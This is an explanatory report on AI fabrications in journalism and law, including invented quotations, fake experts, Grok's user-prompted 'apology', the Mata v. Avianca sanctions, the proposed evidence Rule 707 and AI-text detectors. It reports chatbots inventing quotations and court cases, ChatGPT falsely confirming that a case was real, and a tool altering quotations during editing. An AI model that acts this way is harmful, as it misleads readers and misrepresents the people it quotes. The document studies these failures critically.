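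A reporter who compared Nicolaou's printed remarks with what she had sent would have found that they matched, but the speaker was not genuine. Qwoted, a service that puts reporters in touch with people to quote, removed her profile. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, had reported in July on three other widely published experts who appear not to exist.

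### Quotations that survived editing

In May 2026, five days after Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about what AI does to truth, came out, Benjamin Mullin of The New York Times telephoned him about its quotations. The newspaper's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported that more than half a dozen were false or misattributed. The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told the paper that two quotations attributed to a book of hers were not in it and were also wrong. The quotation from Meredith Broussard of New York University came from a radio interview, not from the book Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre had said the first part of his quotation but not the second, though he found all the ideas compatible with his work.

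In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) later put the number of faulty quotations at 26. The book had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and the editors had challenged citations. By Rosenbaum's account, people caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly. Editing for plausibility would produce this result, and it can achieve little. In McIntyre's case, even the person quoted found the invented half in character. Rosenbaum also writes that the AI "fixed" some quotations during the editing. If so, even quotations that an editor had already confirmed would have needed checking again after the last use of the tool.

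Rosenbaum had disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude in the acknowledgments. He took full responsibility, though he also wondered whether charming but false answers are part of the AI companies' business model. His publisher, BenBella Books, did not respond to the Times. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) argues that a misquoted person would have a case against Rosenbaum and his publisher, but not against Anthropic or OpenAI.

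The technology site Ars Technica published a false quotation in an article by Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI. Edwards was writing about a blog post by the software engineer Scott Shambaugh. He was ill at the time, and he tried to extract exact passages from the post with an experimental AI tool, which refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and somewhere in the process a paraphrase of Shambaugh ended up in his notes as a quotation. He never compared it with the post, which was public. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised to readers and to Shambaugh and called the error an isolated incident, and Ars Technica dismissed Edwards.

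In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer both published a summer reading list that included nonexistent books. The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia had made it with an AI agent for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. The Sun-Times admitted that it had published the section containing the list without any editorial review and without telling readers that another company had supplied it. Buscaglia accepted the blame and King Features ended its relationship with him, but readers in Chicago had trusted the Sun-Times, which had vouched for the list only by printing it.

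The Sacramento Bee sentence that merged different women's experiences came from a tool built by the paper's publisher, McClatchy. CJR reports that McClatchy told its journalists the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". Company policy called for the reporters on the original story to review the new version, so they had to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves, after being told the tool would introduce none. After someone noticed the sentence, the paper removed it without printing a correction, which CJR considers an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy. Evening round-ups made with the same tool have also mixed up the days of the week.

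### A chatbot quoted as if it spoke for its maker

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Many news outlets then reported that Grok had apologised. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) traces the apology to a user who had told the chatbot to write "a heartfelt apology note". The note expressed deep regret and included a claim that xAI, which makes Grok, was reviewing the matter. Grok also produced a defiant non-apology when another user asked for one.

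User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* names The Hill, Newsweek and The Guardian among the outlets that quoted Grok as apologising. Reuters attributed an admission of "safeguard lapses" to the chatbot in a headline, which it later changed. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explained that a user had requested the apology and that xAI had posted nothing, but it still said the chatbot had "admitted" what it did.

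The quotation was accurate, so a journalist who checked it against Grok's post would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was to treat it as evidence about xAI. Unlike Amazon in Löhr's example of Alexa taking an order, xAI had decided nothing about this apology. A stranger had chosen its content, and there was no reason to think the sentence about a review reflected anything happening at the company. Five days later, Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to a Wired count that Techdirt cites.

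The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) argues that reports of an apology from Grok help companies that would rather not answer for their products. A reporter who needs a company's position should ask the company, and if it replies "Legacy Media Lies", the reporter should publish that reply. The outlets that reported an apology instead gave readers the impression that somebody had accepted responsibility when nobody had.

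### Newsroom rules

Newsrooms usually respond to an error by tightening the rules for writers. Ars Technica now forbids staff to use AI tools to generate, extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. A reporter must have worked from the interview, transcript or document. The rule covers the step where Edwards went wrong, and it would also have stopped the invented Poilievre quotation. It doesn't depend on an editor noticing that a quotation sounds wrong, because it applies before anyone knows whether the quotation is false.

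In May 2026, soon after the Poilievre correction, the Times emailed its freelance contributors to remind them that they must not submit anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced, or that anyone has put into such a tool. However, a staff bureau chief had written the Poilievre article. A spokesperson told CJR that the email had nothing to do with recent events. The Times did have a reason to worry about freelancers, because in March it had dropped a book reviewer whose AI tool had copied language from a review in The Guardian. Staff, unlike freelancers, may use AI if they vet what it gives them.

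Other publishers have focused on checking writers' identities. The Ottawa Citizen now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photograph. Tobitt also reports that the news site Crikey removed a contributor's articles for breaking its ban on AI, then admitted that it had not sent her the guidelines beforehand.

Two newspapers came to opposite conclusions about AI-assisted opinion pieces in August 2026. The Financial Times put a notice on a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, stating that he had used AI to condense a longer draft and that the paper's code prohibits this. The Wall Street Journal defended a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who said that of course he had used AI, but "My name is on the piece. It's my message." The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, asked only whether the argument was the author's own and whether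 he had the standing to make it.

Druckenmiller's defence is nearly the same as Sparrow and Flenady's account of vouching, and it is a fair defence of an opinion about bond purchases. His endorsement would give much less support to a quotation or a statistic, because endorsing a quotation does not change whether the speaker said it.

### The Norwegian press council

Journalisten's *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* (2026) reports a case that resembles Poilievre's on a smaller scale. In autumn 2026 the Norwegian press council, Pressens Faglige Utvalg, which judges complaints against news organisations under a code of ethics, ruled against the news site Nettavisen. A May article about European rules on single-use plastic had attributed a remark about plastic ketchup sachets to Anja Bakken Riise, a former leader of an environmental organisation, who had not made it. When the organisation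 objected, the reporter confirmed that the quote was an AI mix-up.

Nettavisen admitted that it had failed to check its sources, but pointed out that it had removed the quotation on the day it learned of the error. The council held that the quick correction did not outweigh the breach. This is reasonable, because a correction helps people who read the article afterwards but does little for those who had already read or repeated it. By the same standard, the sixteen days the Times took to correct the Poilievre quotation would have made its position worse, but a same-day correction would not have cleared it.

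The council also ruled against Nettavisen rather than the reporter. Because Nettavisen had chosen to print the words, it mattered little to the ruling who had pasted them in.

### Court sanctions for invented citations

In 2023, courts began to deal with lawyers citing cases that chatbots had made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, heard in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz did his research with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief. The airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases it cited. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written.

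Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 fine on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and, even more, for standing by them after the other side had raised doubts.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the judge applied, makes responsibility unusually clear. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca was therefore responsible even though a colleague had done the research, and both lawyers were responsible even though the research came from a machine. The rule also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. The court could therefore hold responsible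 the person who used the tool, the person who vouched for the result and the firm that employed them both.

*The Shaky Future of Truth*, from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, notes that AI fabrications have since damaged the reputations of many law firms and even of judges.

### Hearsay and machines

Like the reader, a jury must decide what to believe on the basis of reports, and the law of evidence has a long-standing rule for reports passed from person to person. *Hearsay* is, roughly, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers in court to prove that it is true. American federal courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement.

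Under Rule 805 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can admit hearsay within hearsay, such as a report that repeats another report, only if each layer qualifies separately. Suppose a party in a civil case offers a police report in which an officer wrote that a bystander said the blue car ran a red light. The officer had a duty to keep accurate records, so an exception for official records may cover what the officer wrote. The bystander had no such duty, so their remark needs its own exception, which might apply if they blurted it out in the shock of the crash. Otherwise, the report can be used as evidence that the officer heard the remark, but not that the light was red.

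Each layer must qualify separately because each speaker can misperceive, forget, speak loosely or lie. Recording a false remark accurately does not make it true. Locke made the same point about copies.

This rule works badly when one of the links is a machine. The federal rules define the maker of a statement as a person, so an AI tool's output is not normally hearsay and does not count as a layer. If somebody offered the Carney article in court to prove what Poilievre had said, the rule would require an exception for the newspaper's report of his words, but not for the step from the recording to the text the reporter read, where the error occurred. An older rule would help more, because it normally requires a party who wants to prove the contents of a recording to produce the recording itself rather than a summary.

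The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, has come to a similar view of hearsay. It explains that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Iris would have met much the same difficulty if she had put her question to the tool.

The rules are stricter for expert witnesses, who must show that the methods of any AI tool they rely on to reach an opinion are reliable. The gap concerns witnesses who aren't experts. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no rule squarely prevents a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it (abstract of a forthcoming article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Unlike the committee, Bellin looks to hearsay law for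 the solution.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards for expert testimony if a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same evidence. Some commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already facing one, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

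In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal. The new draft applies to "artificial intelligence" and requires a party to notify the other side before trial. It normally requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The draft note adds that when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence. The party offering it may overcome this by showing how the system was trained and how rarely it makes errors.

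That is Hume's standard, written for judges. Under the draft note, courts would ask whether the tests resembled the case before them. The draft also requires an expert, a person who can answer questions about the machine, which Sparrow and Flenady ask for but Hume did not. The draft would not cover every AI output. Repeating what somebody said in a speech takes no expertise, so an invented quotation would probably fall outside it.

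The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images, and is holding it in reserve. A party who claims that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the other side have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee did not want anyone to force an inquiry just by calling an item a deepfake. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported dealing with the issue.

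Rule 707 has stalled. The committee decided in May not to put the new draft out for comment, and in June the body above it sent the proposal back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the lawyers' group LCJ. Since then, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has reported that officials are moving slowly toward shelving the project, which has been held back by worries about the burden on lawyers and by the difficulty of defining AI. For now, American federal courts have a long-standing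 rule that covers each person who passes on a claim, but no specific rule for the machine that produced it.

### Who takes the blame

Five of the 33 entries in Tobitt's list record that somebody lost a job, a contract or a post over their own use of AI. The five people are Edwards, Buscaglia, the Times's book reviewer, a journalist whom the Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended over invented quotations and experts, and Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive in Ireland whose employer suspended him from a fellowship over invented quotations on his blog. All five had put the AI's output into the text themselves. The list records no editor or manager who lost a post for allowing it to be published.

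The first person to pass on the AI's output usually takes the blame, even though an editor or publisher had a later chance to catch most of these errors. This is partly fair, since the first person generally knew about the tool and could have checked the source.

When the person who first supplied the material can't be reached, responsibility passes to those who published it. Kevin Edwards, an editor at the Mississippi Free Press, published a column by an invented author and told readers that "the mistake was mine". When the publisher built or chose the tool, responsibility tends to be shared so widely that no individual has much of it. The technology site CNET, which used its own AI engine to draft finance articles in 2022, promised to pause until the tool and its editorial processes could prevent "both human and AI errors", and McClatchy admitted no error. An author can also blame someone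 else who worked on the text. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel after readers accused its author of using AI, and the author blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026).

The makers of general-purpose chatbots have rarely been held responsible for published errors. Tobitt's list records no apology or payment from one. The best-known attempt to hold a maker liable in court failed. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked, did not believe it and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company, partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist had not been deceived. Under this reasoning, a maker could be held liable in very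 few situations, because a journalist who checks the output prevents most of the harm, and one who ignores the warning seems to be at fault.

Practice therefore matches Sparrow and Flenady's view on one point, since nearly everyone involved treats "the machine said so" as a weak excuse. Vandermeersch explained that he had trusted AI summaries and should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted replied in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that there was nothing to paraphrase, because she had never expressed the thought.

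Practice fits less well with the idea that each party should answer for what it controlled. The publisher controls the most, but when an error comes out, it usually also runs the investigation and announces the result, even though it has an interest in the outcome. The two outside bodies described here, the Norwegian council and the New York court, both held an organisation responsible. Two rulings are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that newsrooms blame individuals partly because the publisher decides who is at fault.

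### What the list leaves out

Press Gazette's list includes only errors and breaches that somebody found. Outsiders found most of them, including readers, rival journalists, an author whose plot a magazine had got wrong, and people who denied saying words attributed to them. An invented remark attributed to an obscure or anonymous source has nobody to deny it. The list is also selective in what it counts as a scandal. It includes the columns by Hausmann and Druckenmiller, in which nobody alleged an invented fact, and it covers famous titles better than small local papers, where the newspaper scan by Russell and colleagues found far more AI text.

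The list also doesn't show how many AI-assisted articles had no problems. The 33 entries could be nearly all the serious failures in a large and mostly accurate output, or only the small share that people noticed. The total output is certainly large, since single writers, such as one Waugh found at Quartz, were publishing more than 50 articles a day.

Two audits checked a complete set of articles. CNET reviewed all 77 articles drafted with its AI engine and issued corrections on 41 of them, or 53%, though many of the corrections were minor, such as transposed numbers. The Dutch journalist Menno van den Bos checked 53 of Vandermeersch's blog posts and found quotations he could not verify in 15, or 28%. Both audits began because somebody had already noticed a fault, so the rates are probably higher than a randomly chosen newsroom would find. Vandermeersch had noticed false quotations in two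 of his own articles in late 2025 but had not corrected them, and they became public only after van den Bos investigated.

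## Which signs should prompt a check

People found most of the errors on Press Gazette's list by noticing something odd and investigating. Readers and journalists can't investigate everything, so they need to know which oddities are worth checking. Philosophers have a theory of when new information should weaken a belief, and there is some evidence of how well particular signs predict errors.

### How defeaters work

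*The Structure of Defeat*, by Graham and Lyons, explains and amends the philosopher John Pollock's classic account of defeaters. In one example, Carol sees what looks like an apple, then picks it up and finds that it feels and weighs like polished stone. Her new experience is a rebutting defeater because it gives her a reason to believe that the object isn't an apple. An undercutting defeater, on Pollock's definition, is a reason to think that she might have had the same original evidence even if her belief were false. For a newspaper quotation, that means a reason to think that the paper might have printed the words even if the speaker had never said them.

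Graham and Lyons point out that Pollock's classic definitions treat defeat as all or nothing. They prefer definitions that let a defeater weaken a reason without destroying it. Those definitions suit news better, since most signs of AI error should lower a reader's confidence only a little.

The distinction between doubts that people have and doubts that they ought to have comes from Jennifer Lackey. In one of her examples, an otherwise reliable optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice dismisses this for no good reason, walks out and sees a car accident. On Lackey's view, she isn't justified in believing what she saw, because she ought to have believed the optometrist.

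Lackey also thinks that having a doubt can make a belief unjustified, even if the doubt is groundless. Graham and Lyons reject this. Suppose a reader decides, without evidence, that AI makes up every quotation in the Times. On Lackey's view, the reader is no longer justified in believing any of those quotations. Graham and Lyons would say that the reader should drop the suspicion instead. Their answer is more plausible, since otherwise people could lose good reasons for belief by becoming paranoid.

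Sanford Goldberg extends the idea to evidence a person never received. In *Should have known*, he argues that someone should have known a fact if other people legitimately expect something of her that requires knowing it. Such expectations often come with a job. In *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, Simion (2024) illustrates the view with a doctor who still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because he has missed the widely available evidence that bacteria cause them.

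Goldberg mentions a case in which no sanitation worker has seen that some bins are full, and notes that it is tempting to say the Sanitation Department itself should have known. Iris's unread reply on Bluesky is similar. Perhaps nobody could expect the reporter to read Bluesky every day, but readers can expect a newspaper to have someone watching for complaints, so the Times arguably should have known of Iris's doubt within a day or two.

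Simion objects that social practices can be bad. If a society had no practice of believing people who report sexual assault, Goldberg's account would wrongly imply that its members could ignore them. Newsrooms would face a milder version of this problem if reporters generally stopped checking their AI tools' output against recordings and readers stopped expecting them to. Goldberg's account would then give us less reason to fault a reporter who didn't check, even though her tool would be no more accurate. A reporter's duty to check should therefore depend on how accurate her tool has been as well as on custom.

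Defeaters can themselves be defeated. *Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a well-known case in which a man sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library. But she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so anyone who learns this can go back to believing that Tom did it. Similarly, if a politician denied a genuine quotation and blamed AI, a recording of the remark would defeat the denial.

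Gilbert Harman describes a harder case, in which Jill reads a true newspaper report of an assassination, written by a reporter who saw it, but misses a false denial on national television. Harman thinks she doesn't know the assassination happened, because there is evidence against it that she hasn't seen. If he is right, a widespread false rumour that AI invented a real quotation could stop readers from knowing the quotation is real, even if they never heard the rumour, but it would not make their belief irrational.

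### Whether higher stakes call for more checking

A woman remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays. Most people would say that she knows this if little depends on it, but if being wrong would make her miss a vital payment, it is tempting to say that she doesn't know and ought to ask. The philosopher Jason Stanley concludes from such cases that knowledge depends partly on what is at stake. Fantl and McGrath have argued for a related view, that when someone knows something, any remaining weakness in her evidence makes no difference to what she should do.

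Their opponents reply that people often ought to check things they already know. In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) gives the example of surgeons who know that they have to amputate the right arm but should still look at the chart. If so, the need to check doesn't show that knowledge is missing. The book chapter *Inquiry*, which defends the view that knowledge depends on interests, counts this among the three most serious objections to that view. In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard explains that a second look can add something to knowledge, such as certainty or a belief that will stand up better to later challenges.

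Experiments haven't settled whether the stakes affect people's judgments about who knows something. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, which describes a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, reports that stakes rarely affect people's answers when researchers fix a character's evidence and ask whether she knows. Stakes consistently matter when researchers ask how much evidence she would need to collect. Shurakov found that people were more likely to withdraw a claim to know something when the stakes rose. In an experiment by Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019), participants were more willing to say that someone could know without checking when the stakes were low. People may be confusing whether somebody knows with whether she has done enough checking.

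Someone deciding whether to check can leave that dispute aside. Let *q* be the chance that a claim is false, *d* the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* the harm of relying on the false claim, and *k* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

q · d · L > k

Suppose a reporter can check a quotation in five minutes by playing a video, and the check would certainly expose an invented one. If the chance of a bad quotation is 12%, the rate per answer in the broadcasters' audit, she should check if avoiding the error is worth more than 42 minutes of her time. Avoiding a newspaper correction is surely worth more than that. If a reader needs half an hour to search a month of speeches, and the chance of an error is 1%, she should check only if avoiding the error is worth more than 50 hours of her time. It is worth far less than that if she only wants to repeat the claim at dinner,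 but perhaps not if she is about to sue over it.

This also explains what is wrong with checking the stove over and over. Friedman finds it hard to say why this should be a fault in someone's thinking, since each look adds evidence. But each look also lowers *q*, so another look soon isn't worth the effort.

Palmira (2024), in *Higher-order evidence and the duty to double-check*, argues that evidence about the reliability of one's own belief creates a duty to check it. Checking is a sensible response to most signs of AI error, because they are seldom strong enough to justify disbelief. The newspaper scan gives a rough estimate that 1% of claims in American newspapers are false. A sign ten times as common among false claims as among true ones would raise the probability that a claim is false from 1% to about 9%. The sign would have to be 99 times as common to make the claim as likely to be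 false as true.

### A disclosure of AI use

A notice that AI helped to produce an article is an undercutting defeater, usually a weak one. The nearest evidence of its predictive value is the newspaper scan. If each article makes ten claims, the scan implies that about 5% of claims in AI-generated articles are false, so even a notice on a fully AI-generated article would cast doubt on about 19 true claims for every false one.

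Newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI, so the lack of a notice is no reassurance. When a notice does raise doubt, the best answer is to name the person who checked the article and describe the check, for example by stating that a particular editor compared every quotation with the recording. Readers can then put questions to that editor, which they can't do if the newspaper only makes a general promise of human review.

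### Quotations and experts that nobody can trace

Politicians' public speeches are usually recorded, so failing to find a quotation in them is evidence that it was invented (a rebutting defeater). The more thorough the search, the stronger this evidence is. Suppose that 1% of quotations are invented. If a quick web search finds 90% of genuine quotations, a quotation it misses has a 9% chance of being invented. If a search of complete transcripts finds 99.5% of genuine quotations, the chance is 67%. Iris's search through the March speeches was closer to the transcript search.

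Peter Vandermeersch, the former newspaper executive who put invented quotations on his blog, attributed remarks to eight people and cited an issue of the Columbia Journalism Review as the source. None of the eight appeared in that issue, so a reader who checked its contents could have doubted all eight attributions.

Being unable to trace an expert is a reason to doubt the source, and so an undercutting defeater. For example, CBS News, the New York Post and other outlets had quoted James Allen as a finance expert dozens of times. He failed the identity checks at Qwoted, the service that connects reporters with experts, and had repeatedly sent it AI-generated material. His LinkedIn profile later disappeared, and he didn't answer Waugh's requests for proof that he existed. But finding the person isn't always enough. Qwoted's chief executive, Dan Simon, told Waugh that some real experts claim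 expertise they don't have.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this sign gives a false alarm, but it must often do so for private interviews, anonymous sources and people who keep off the internet. A recording answers the doubt about a quotation, and a video call and proof of qualifications together answer most doubts about an expert. Editors can also act on a smaller oddity. *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how a suspicious pitch led Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, to a freelancer who had published fake stories in major outlets.

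### A quotation that fits the story too well

The invented Poilievre quotation opens with the question of whether "these turncoats have any shred of integrity left". The genuine remark that replaced it, which Cyca calls considerably less swashbuckling, starts "My personal opinion is that" and goes on to propose a petition. Language models tend to produce probable sentences, so if a model may have supplied a quotation, an exact fit with what the story needs is an undercutting defeater, a reason to trust the quotation a little less.

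On its own, a quotation's fit with the story is a poor reason to check it. Reporters choose quotations because they suit the story, so nearly every genuine quotation in print would prompt a check. The sign is more useful to a person who knows that AI supplied several quotations and has time to check only some of them. She should not skip the ones that sound right.

A claim that fits what people expect is dangerous because they are less inclined to check it. In The Martello Journal's *We Got Hosed* (2026), the editors of a literary magazine apologise for publishing a piece that they are now fairly sure AI wrote. It touched on their own objections to AI, and they admit that they enjoyed having their beliefs confirmed and missed flaws they might otherwise have caught. They suspect that the AI may have had access to their earlier issues. If a quotation is in doubt, only the recording or transcript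 can settle the matter, because judging whether the words are in character means relying on fit again.

### Reports that share a tool

When two outlets have taken a claim from the same AI tool, the second report adds less support than it seems to, but the first is as strong or weak as it was. The main evidence for this sign is the probability calculation for reports that share a source. Readers hardly ever know which tools newsrooms use. Identical wording is a clue, but it would also be expected from two reporters who attended the same speech.

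A reader can more easily notice that nobody else has reported something. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg says that reasoning from an absence of news is familiar and often justified. A sports fan can infer that a team hasn't traded its star player, because the fan would have heard. But Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. The inference works only for events that other outlets would have wanted to report.

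A party leader's public demand that defectors resign that night would be widely reported, at least in Canada. If a search had found it only in an American newspaper weeks later, that would have been moderately strong evidence that the demand was never made (a rebutting defeater). Missing coverage is a misleading sign for exclusives, local news and minor remarks. An account from another reporter who was at the event would resolve the doubt, but a second article that cites the first would not.

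### Subjects on which AI often errs

In the broadcasters' audit, about half of the answers to some questions had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with fewer than one in ten for an easy question. Few other signs separate good answers from bad ones as clearly as the type of question. Someone using an AI tool should therefore check answers that involve recent events, exact figures or attributed remarks. Even for the worst questions, though, this sign is a false alarm about half the time.

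A subject that AI tools handle badly is an undercutting defeater only if AI was involved in producing the claim. A reader who merely sees a death toll in a newspaper has much less reason to worry, although breaking news is hard for human reporters too. The list of difficult subjects also needs updating as tools change. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) note in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that models can do well at one task and fail unexpectedly at a similar one, so a user may not notice when a tool has moved to a task it does badly. They ask for links that let a user confirm that a source supports the specific claim. For a death toll, a link to a dated official document would do this.

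### Fluent and formulaic writing

Karnatak and colleagues cite research showing that people treat fluent, confident writing as a sign of credibility even when it isn't evidence of accuracy. AI tools write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so readers should give fluency almost no weight as evidence for or against a claim.

Stock phrases and predictable constructions can suggest that AI wrote a text, which provides a weak undercutting defeater, but many people write that way. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote entirely herself. She has since changed her style, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that other authors are changing theirs too. If this continues,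 style will become a worse guide to who wrote a text, and it was never a good guide to whether the claims were true. Checking a claim requires a source, since drafts and notes can only settle who wrote the text.

### The verdict of an AI-text detector

The best detectors now hardly ever mistake wholly human writing for AI writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and found no errors. A sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 1.5%, but larger tests also found very few false alarms. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier language models, used as detectors, had false alarm rates near zero on 9,687 human documents. They are also cheaper. OpenAI's Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents, and Pangram costs $376. Detectors still vary in quality. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained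 LLMs* (2026) ranked seven of them and scored Pangram 0.982 and GPTZero 0.909. Originality.ai caught more AI text but also wrongly flagged more human text.

Mixed writing is much harder. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were very rare for the label "AI" but far more common once the label "mixed" counted as well. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested them on research abstracts, with these results:

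| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after light AI editing | 64% | 38% |
| Abstracts from 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| The same abstracts after light AI editing | 80% | 49% |
| AI rewrites, reworded to avoid detection | Under 4% | Under 4% |

The third row doesn't give a false alarm rate, since some of those researchers had probably used AI. The second and fourth rows show how easily a person who wrote her own text and asked AI to tidy it could be accused, and the last row shows how easily someone who wants to deceive can avoid accusation.

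The length of the text run through an AI detector matters as well. An accuser told the essayist Freddie deBoer that Pangram had classified a 300-word section of one of his essays as entirely AI-written. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram classified the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, as entirely human-written. It did the same for smaller pieces of the section. He says that he never uses AI to write or edit.

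When few texts are AI-written, a large share of a detector's accusations can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags one human text in 1,000. If 9% of the texts are AI-written, about 99% of its accusations are correct. If only one text in 1,000 is AI-written, about half of its accusations are wrong.

Agreement between two AI detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same thing can mislead both. The Martello Journal's editors ran the suspect piece through Pangram and Winston, and both gave it a 100% probability of being AI-generated. The editors reasoned that such agreement was astronomically unlikely for human work, but that follows only if the detectors' errors are unrelated. The contributor, who denies using AI to write the piece, suggested that a grammar checker might have caused the results, and it could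 have misled both detectors. The editors had other evidence, including similar results for the contributor's other work and the absence of any notes or drafts. They sensibly decided not to name the contributor.

Even when a detector correctly identifies a text as AI-written, the result only weakens the reason to trust the text's claims and doesn't show that they are false. Finding a source for each claim addresses that doubt better than running a second detector. Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press, who withdrew three more planned columns after publishing one by an invented author, told Press Gazette that detectors "aren't very reliable". Detectors are more reliable than that on columns written entirely by AI, like those, but his description is fair for a reporter's article with one pasted AI sentence.

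### The signs in the Poilievre case

On 14 April, the people in the chain could have noticed very different things.

| Sign | Reporter | Editor | Ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplied the words | Knew it | Could ask | Had no way to know |
| No recording matched them | Could play the linked video | Could ask for the source | Could search a month of speeches |
| The words fitted the story | Visible | Visible | Visible |
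| No other outlet had them | Could search | Could search | Could search |
| AI often misquotes people | Should have known | Relevant only if AI was involved | Relevant only if AI was involved |
| Formulaic style | Too little text to judge | Too little text to judge | Too little text to judge |
| A detector's verdict | Unnecessary | Probably "human" | Probably "human" |

The reporter had several strong signs, and she could have followed them up with very little effort. The date of the linked video may have been another. She had asked for Poilievre's most recent remarks, and the article dated the quotation to March, but the corrected article quotes a speech from April. If the linked video was of the April speech, its date alone would have shown that something was wrong.

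Unless an editor asked where the words came from, the only sign she had was the close fit, which is too common to act on. Asking that about every direct quotation takes seconds and doesn't depend on suspicion. An ordinary reader had no sign that justified half an hour of searching, so believing the quotation was rational. A reader who saw Iris's reply the next day had a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that the quotation was false, and should at least have stopped repeating the words until somebody produced the speech.

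### Whether AI now undercuts all news

Many readers now know that some reporters use AI without saying so. Because any quotation could be another invention, this knowledge should lower their confidence in everything they read. It would be a serious threat to all those beliefs if defeat were all or nothing, but undercutting defeat comes in degrees. On the illustrative figures used earlier, confidence in an ordinary claim falls from 98% to 97% if 9% of items come unchecked from AI, and to 92% if half do.

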